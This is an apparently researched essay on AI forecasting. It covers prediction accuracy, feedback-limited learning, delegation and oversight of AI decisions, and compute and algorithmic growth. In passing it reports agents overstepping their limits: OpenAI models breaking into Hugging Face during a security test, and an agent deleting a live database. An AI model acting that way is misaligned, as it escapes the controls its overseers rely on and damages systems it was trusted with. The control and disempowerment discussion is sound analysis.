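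The study became known for a different finding, that experts' dates looked just like those of amateurs, and this one was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. As a result Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both men accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

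| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The clustering still appears in three of the four groups, though each group is small. It is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI. They may have known the most about AGI, or may have chosen the work because they were hopeful.

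This is good evidence that a forecaster's date deserves little weight by itself, but much weaker evidence that machines will never have judgement, because a forecast can be wrong about the date and still right about the event. People who publish dates are also unusual. A survey of computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973 suggests that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

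Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. Managers can predict grind fairly well, and Moore's law may be the best example of it, but nobody has a good way to predict insight. Anyone who uses Moore's law to predict a date for AI therefore has to show that no new insight is necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters did not do this.

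Growth in computing power may also stop. In his MIT Technology Review essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks (2017), a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, warned against assuming that such growth will continue. His example was the iPod, Apple's music player. For about $400, it held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 gigabytes in 2007. If capacity had kept doubling every year, an iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year held 256 gigabytes because customers had no use for more.

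The computing power behind AI has not reached such a limit so far. Patel (2025) estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, but argued that this cannot last beyond 2030 because chips, electricity and money will run short. Both statements are compatible with Brooks's warning, because he did not specify when growth in a given technology would slow. Another of his "sins" works in the opposite direction, since people tend to overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually. Brooks has since accepted that some old predictions he once used as examples of failure came true decades later. Simon's chess champion, for example, arrived in 1997, thirty years late.

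### The argument from feedback

Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. Research on expertise finds that experts do well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AI may wait decades to find out. Quick feedback also matters for machines, and this is the sceptics' best argument.

Developers train models on mathematics and programming by letting them attempt a problem many times. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps behind the better attempts more likely. If each attempt takes one minute to make and score, one copy of the model gets 525,600 results in a year. If a company wants to train a model to choose which products to develop, a result may take a year, and the company never learns how the rejected products would have sold. A thousand copies could make a thousand choices at once, but all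 the results would arrive at the end of the year, and the model would need another year to try out what it had learned.

A simulated market would be quicker, but somebody has to decide how its customers behave and what counts as success. The model then learns to do well by that standard, even where the standard is wrong. Some work takes even longer to judge. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, discussed how it can take a century for the value of a conceptual breakthrough to become clear.

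In Cotra's model, slow feedback only increases the computing power needed for training, so more computing power is enough to overcome it. Sceptics answer that slow feedback also increases the calendar time and human attention needed, which chips do not supply. It remains open how much of the added requirement is time and attention rather than computing power. People learn to judge products from a few dozen cases in a career, so thousands of results a year cannot be strictly necessary. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would avoid most of the difficulty.

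Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up his transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks. His main complaint was that they did not improve, whereas a human editor notices mistakes, works out what the audience likes and gets better month by month. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but did not retain them afterwards.

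Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next. No notes, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. He therefore thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he cited the industry's own spending as support. Companies were paying for training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which he argued would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves.

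Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the first essay that the difference is one of degree. People also learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He said models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but were improving in both respects.

AI models still do not learn as an employee does. In Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney note that a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, the experience did not change them. This is true of the models but slightly understates what a whole system can do, because an agent can keep notes and its developer can use records of its work to train the next version. Patel's saxophone example gives reason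 to doubt that notes are enough.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. In November he said he expected it by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered $1 million each, in 88 hours.

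If the argument from feedback is right, AI should progress quickly in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Patel concedes that AI has been much better at finding proofs and counterexamples than at inventing theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less than mathematics does, because a laboratory can run an experiment to find out whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better.

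Patel has not withdrawn his complaint that models don't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". But he now expects a solution sooner than he did in 2025, when he assumed that human researchers would need years to find one. He now expects AI to do that research, and to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Someone who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had made much the same argument in reply to his June 2025 essay.

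The argument depends on AI research being checkable and on improvements found by checking carrying over to work that nobody can check. Cindy Wu, a critic, objected to the first condition, saying that choosing a good measure is most of the work. Patel offered several measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. In support of the second condition, he pointed out that researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that the models then proved useful elsewhere. That is evidence of carry-over, but all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 did not produce a model that could do his video editor's job, which suggests that carry-over has limits. He expects another advance of similar size to produce a model that can do it.

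The argument from feedback does not set a permanent limit, unlike Dreyfus's claim about digital computers, and researchers can test it without settling what judgement is. They can choose tasks that take a human expert the same time, some with results that a program can score immediately and others with results that are late or disputed, and compare how fast models improve on each kind. If the gap closes as computing power grows, the sceptics lose their best argument. Patel proposes a more everyday test of whether an AI video editor, after six months in the job, understands what he and his audience want as well as a person would.

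## The case that machines decide only what people hand over

A bank that lets a program approve loans can withdraw that permission. People who hold the last of the three views think this will stay true however skilled the program becomes, because a machine has only the authority that people grant it. They can accept most of what forecasters expect of computing power and still doubt that machines will override anyone. Their critics mostly agree that people will hand over the decisions, but doubt that people will notice how much they have given away or be able to take it back.

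### Wiener and Samuel

Both positions appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) disputed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts) and adjusted its strategy based on earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat its programmer.

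Wiener worried about speed more than intelligence. He thought people could probably understand any machine eventually, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and may be bankrupt with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know that he should. Similarly, a machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt, they must make certain that its goal is the one they "really desire".

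Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. In later comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's concern about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified".

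Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. The bottle factory has no will and pursues the goal its owner gave it, as Samuel insisted, but it still ruins its owner. Samuel's reply argues that machines have no purposes of their own, but it doesn't address purposes that people state badly. It is also weaker for neural networks, because their developers do not write the rules by which a network gets from one aim to another. Wiener did not show that people would often leave fast machines unattended, and a sensible factory owner would count the bottles every week.

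In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply much the same argument as Samuel's to today's AI agents. When an agent deletes a company's live database, they trace the decision to the people who set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. In their view, blaming the agent's "autonomy" distracts from those people. But they also describe failures that no single person controlled, and agents that act too fast for anyone to intervene, which was Wiener's point. An organisation can therefore hand over a decision without any single person choosing to.

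### AI as normal technology

The best-known modern statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

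Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. A program that predicts perfectly which borrowers will repay still cannot lend money until a bank connects it to an account. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, people owe their power more to their tools than to raw intelligence, and AI will be one of those tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For this reason, they worry less than most forecasters about AI that builds better AI.

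They also expect the large effects of AI to take decades, even if capabilities advance rapidly, because it takes time to turn a new method into a product, for people to learn to use it, and for organisations, laws and habits to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it.

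Radiology is their favourite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to Prospect. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Narayanan observed that nobody has identified anything radiologists still do better than AI that would explain why they kept their jobs. This supports his claim that machines do not take over work just because they are capable of it. It is weaker evidence about who makes the decisions, since a hospital can employ more radiologists while each of them relies more heavily on the software.

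Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without approving every decision. *AI as Normal Technology* lists other methods that engineers already use, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) and "least privilege" (giving a program only the access its task needs). A bank could cap each loan at $20,000, halt all lending automatically if the daily total doubles, and have auditors check a sample of decisions every week. None of these controls requires the program to share the bank's aims. Automatic limits also answer part of Wiener's objection, because they work as fast as the machine they limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control.

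Narayanan and Kapoor do not think control will be particularly hard to achieve. This is the weakest part of the case, because a limit is useful only if the system stays inside it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not stay inside theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to forecast beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but does not vastly outclass people at most tasks. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it does, people will find its advice harder to check and resist, and the argument for easy control will need revision.

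### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues accept that people will hand over decisions voluntarily, but argue that people could still permanently lose control, even if no machine plots or disobeys.

The process starts with competition. Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and prices, a company that insists on checking each decision becomes slower and more expensive than competitors that don't, and loses customers to them. Companies therefore profit each time they hand over a decision. Governments face the same pressure from rival states, especially in defence.

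Taking the decisions back gets harder over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, sometimes before it has replaced them. For example, a bank with 50 loan officers might let its program decide who gets a loan. As the officers retired, the bank would have no reason to train others. After fifteen years the directors would still have every legal right to return the decisions to people, but nobody at the bank would know how to make them, and competitors without loan officers would charge less, so the bank could not afford to rebuild its staff.

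Kulveit and colleagues then extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They believe economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses mostly produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on wages needs a healthy and educated population, but it would need one less if it were funded by taxes on AI profits, as is already the case in some states funded by oil. Rulers know that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, but an automated force might remove that check. Elections could continue while politicians depended on AI to tell them what to enact and even what existing laws mean.

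Some obvious remedies make this worse. For example, if machines take most of the work, the state could tax their owners and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view depends on limits outside the machine, such as laws, professional norms and the caution of employers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change those institutions. Companies that profit from automation will have the money and the motive to lobby against the rules that restrain it.

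The argument holds only if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, which is a very strong condition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. Competition also does not always favour less oversight, because a bank whose unsupervised program makes bad loans goes out of business too. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures without measuring them, but they do suggest what to measure, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Regular figures on these would do more than further argument to settle whether the process is under way.

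### What happens when people keep the last word

One part of the argument is easier to test: whether handing over a decision improves the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

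The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues put them on a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores spread, and g also includes a small correction for small samples. Compared with people working alone, teams did much better, with g at 0.64. Compared with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, they did worse:

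| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each worked alone | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the overall result puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores. But the results in the last two rows differ sharply. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the same researchers used bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the machine, while people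 who are worse than the machine tend to overrule it when it is right.

Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, but newer research has found a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each step, so individual numbers may be wrong.

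This weakens the case for keeping control by giving a person the final decision. Where the AI is already better than the staff, their review lowers accuracy and adds to the wage bill, which gives companies the incentive Kulveit and colleagues describe. The number of such tasks is growing. However, the experiments measured average performance on short tasks. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, and she can be held responsible in a way that software cannot. Teams also did better in the newer experiments when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that this was the cause. Still, the result suggests that dividing the work in advance may preserve more useful human control than having a person check everything.

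Reviewers may not prevent the disasters either. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined research on how people supervise algorithms in government and elsewhere. The great majority of it suggested that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases, or make up for its inflexibility. Green argued that requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it reassures officials enough to adopt a system they might otherwise have rejected and lets the system's sellers and buyers escape blame when it fails. If he is right, an organisation may have handed a decision to an algorithm even though its procedures still assign it to a person.

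### Acne cream and personal agents

A pilot in Utah is an unusually clear example of a planned handover. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Review loosens in stages:

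| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

Starting with patient 101, the AI no longer has to wait for a physician's approval, which moves it from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation.

The stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 200 and the physician notices every such case. There is a 61% chance that none occurs among the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance among the first 500. If the rate is one patient in 2,000, the chance of no case among the first 500 is 78%. Green's findings make these figures optimistic, since a physician who has just approved ninety good prescriptions may read the next one less carefully. The short list of treatments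 therefore probably protects patients more than the review does, because it limits how much harm a bad choice can cause.

So far this case fits the view that machines decide only what people hand over. Officials chose the drugs, the company and the schedule, and they can end the pilot. The case also shows how one handover leads to the next. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and now it allows an AI to issue new prescriptions.

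Millions of people are handing over decisions with far less planning. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own, through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

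Someone who connects an email account to an agent makes one decision, after which the agent may make thousands. No regulator or physician reviews the first hundred. Users can disconnect the account at any time, but doing so does not take back messages already sent. Many will learn of a bad decision only when the recipient replies, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory, though on a smaller scale.

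The speed of this adoption counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. A commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, reported that "he", apparently Narayanan, would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such assistants are now on sale, but it is less clear whether they work well enough to meet his condition, because the number of accounts doesn't show how many users let an agent spend money or write to people without asking first.

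### What experts expected by 2035

In the summer of 2022, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. In total, 56% said no and 44% said yes, according to Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023).

The result is a weak forecast. The organisers invited experts and "highly engaged netizens" rather than drawing a random sample, and everyone replied before ChatGPT was released. People who answered "yes" may have been expressing hope as well as expectation. The question was about design, so a "no" does not mean that machines will seize control. The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. Pessimists thought that companies and governments had little incentive to give users control, and that most people would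 choose convenience anyway. Optimists expected customers to demand control and businesses to supply it.

Paul Jones of the University of North Carolina observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. Jamais Cascio, of the Institute for the Future, thought the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing they are in control. They would choose freely among the options a system showed them without knowing which ones it had left out, so the system would still determine much of the outcome.

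In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, another forecaster, Paul Saffo, predicted that AI will never be truly autonomous and will always work for someone, though usually not for the user. A ride-hailing company's software, for example, works out how much it can charge before the passenger walks away. The company, rather than the passenger or the driver, handed over the decision about the price, and it kept the benefit. Samuel's claim that machines carry out human intentions can therefore be true without reassuring the people affected.

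Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, expected the division of decisions between people and machines to depend on risk. The more likely an AI is to be wrong, and the worse the consequences, the more important it is that people stay in control. He could imagine people delegating simple investments, but not fully automating life-and-death medical decisions. Utah's acne pilot is consistent with this, since the state chose a condition where mistakes are rarely dangerous. The main objection to Perrault's rule is that some of the most dangerous decisions arise where the side that acts first wins, and Cascio expected people to hand over more and more in those situations.

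### Rules that reserve decisions for people

Laws can remove some of the competitive pressure to drop human oversight by requiring rival companies to keep it too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include most programs that assess people's creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

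In most cases, then, the Act lets a machine make the decision as long as a person can intervene. A bank's program could decide every personal loan if a trained employee could reverse its decisions. The Act does name over-reliance, the problem Green described, as a danger. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and Article 14 doesn't require evidence that the people in charge catch mistakes. Medsker and Virmani report that the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027 and 2028, and that the EU has withdrawn a separate directive on liability for harm that AI causes.

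Weapons are a harder test, because a country that keeps people in charge of them may lose to one that doesn't. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

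Nine days after the agreement, the Pentagon set a deadline of 1 October 2027 in an internal memo for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, as DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command will bring together the American military's work on drones, many of which people still control. If both schedules hold, the command will have been running for about a year when the experts finish their draft.

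## How fast computing power is growing and how much of AI progress it explains

Forecasts that put human-level AI in the 2030s assume that effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, will keep growing about tenfold a year. Better chips account for less than a fifth of that growth. The rest comes from companies buying more chips and researchers improving algorithms, and neither trend has a sixty-year record like Moore's law.

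### What replaced faster clocks

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching depends on three quantities:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the charge each transistor moves per volt, and clock speed is the number of steps the chip takes per second. If engineers shrink every dimension to 70% of its former size, capacitance and voltage also fall to 70%, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed, so each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power. It also takes up 0.49 times the area. A square centimetre of chip therefore holds about twice as many transistors, each 43% faster, and gives off the same heat.

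Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because at very low voltages a transistor never switches off fully, so current constantly leaks through it. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1) in half the area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square centimetre. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004 and cancelled the 4-gigahertz version. Clock speeds rose 38-fold in the ten years before that and by about 60% in the twenty years after.

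As transistors kept shrinking, designers fit more of them on each chip and used the extra ones to do more calculations at once. Ordinary processors gained several cores, and graphics processors gained thousands of simple arithmetic units. This does little to speed up a program in which each step needs the result of the last. It suits neural networks very well, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and millions of those multiplications can happen at the same time. Designers later added circuits used only for this kind of multiplication.

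Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, compared two chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier. The GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or 1.5-fold a year. But the GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors, so transistors per dollar rose only about 2.5-fold in nine years, or 10% a year. The prices include Nvidia's profit and the memory attached to the chip, so the number of transistors manufacturers can make per dollar probably grew faster than 10% a year. Even so, much of the improvement that people call Moore's law in AI now comes from better chip design.

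Instead of relying on faster clocks, companies also wire huge numbers of chips together in one building, and the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, could train it in under two hours.

### Three growth rates and their product

Effective compute is computing power per dollar multiplied by dollars spent and by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the three grow by factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. Without algorithmic efficiency, the product is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report for the largest training runs over the past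 decade.

Logarithms show how much each factor contributes, because they turn a product into a sum. A factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

| Factor | Growth per year | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 0.18 | 17% |
| Spending | 2.5× | 0.40 | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25× | 1.05 | 100% |

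The chips' share is 18% when measured against the rounded total of 10. It drops to 11% if computing power per dollar grows only 1.3-fold a year, the historical rate for AI chips that Epoch AI uses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Either way, it is the smallest of the three shares. If chips stopped improving and the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year.

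The latest figures are slightly higher. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These figures are consistent, since 3.5 times the spending at 1.49 times the performance per dollar would buy about 5.2 times the computing power. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

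All of these rates are less steady than they look. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Companies also disclose little about training. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The best model doesn't always have the largest training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model.

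### How much of the progress comes from computing power

To find out how growth in effective compute affects model performance, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed whatever the equation could not predict to the individual model.

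In this equation, ten times the computing power would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress that all developers shared had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 7.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computing power, and find that growth in computing power alone could account for all of the improvement at the frontier.

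That result probably overstates the role of computing power. The best early model in their data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, and they estimate that the best late one, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power. But GPT-4, which was much better than Llama 2, was already on sale in March 2023. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so even Grok 4's training run was only about 25 times as large. If computing power contributed a factor of 25 and shared progress contributed their factor of 7.5, computing power accounts for about 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, close to the 55% share for chips and spending in the table above.

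Computing power explains much less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32% of the differences in scores. Mertens and colleagues found that one company's models could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turned computing power into performance. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold. A developer therefore needs an enormous data centre to build the best model in the world, but much less computing power to match last year's abilities.

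### Measuring better algorithms

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes two ways to estimate it. One is to choose a level of ability and measure how fast the computing power needed to reach it fell across models released over the years. With only a few models to compare, this method can produce absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing power. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

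The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, as Mertens and colleagues did. But computing power and algorithms improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reduces this problem by combining many tests into one scale of ability, on which models trained years apart can be compared. Its central estimate is a sixfold gain per year, with a range from 2 to 50. Earlier work by Ho and colleagues found a threefold gain, but it assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

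Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This uncertainty matters a great deal for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because the three factors multiply to 7.5 if the rate is twofold a year and to 37.5 if it is tenfold.

Treating algorithms as a separate factor has a further problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with improvements removed and measured how much more computing power the models needed to do equally well. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

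The missing gains seem to come from two changes whose value grows with computing power. The first was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. It replaced networks that read text one word at a time, and was 7.9 times as efficient as they were at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. The second, in 2022, was to train models on more text relative to their size. Extrapolating to the scale of training in 2023 gives an efficiency gain of 352 times from the transformer, 3.7 times from the higher ratio of text to model size, and 2.6 times from everything else. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360 times, and the two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

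For a researcher with a small budget, the same decade of inventions brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law alone would have brought in ten years. So much of the gain listed under algorithms in the table is available only to developers who keep adding computing power.

There is little evidence for this at the scale that matters, because Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results across about five powers of ten. Better training data may explain much of the gap instead. Developers now filter their data carefully and use large models to produce training material for small ones. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho thinks both explanations are partly right, but points out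 that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if better algorithms help only at larger scale.

### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how far AI progress would slow if computing power grew more slowly. They measured progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability. Their model has two equations:

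time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

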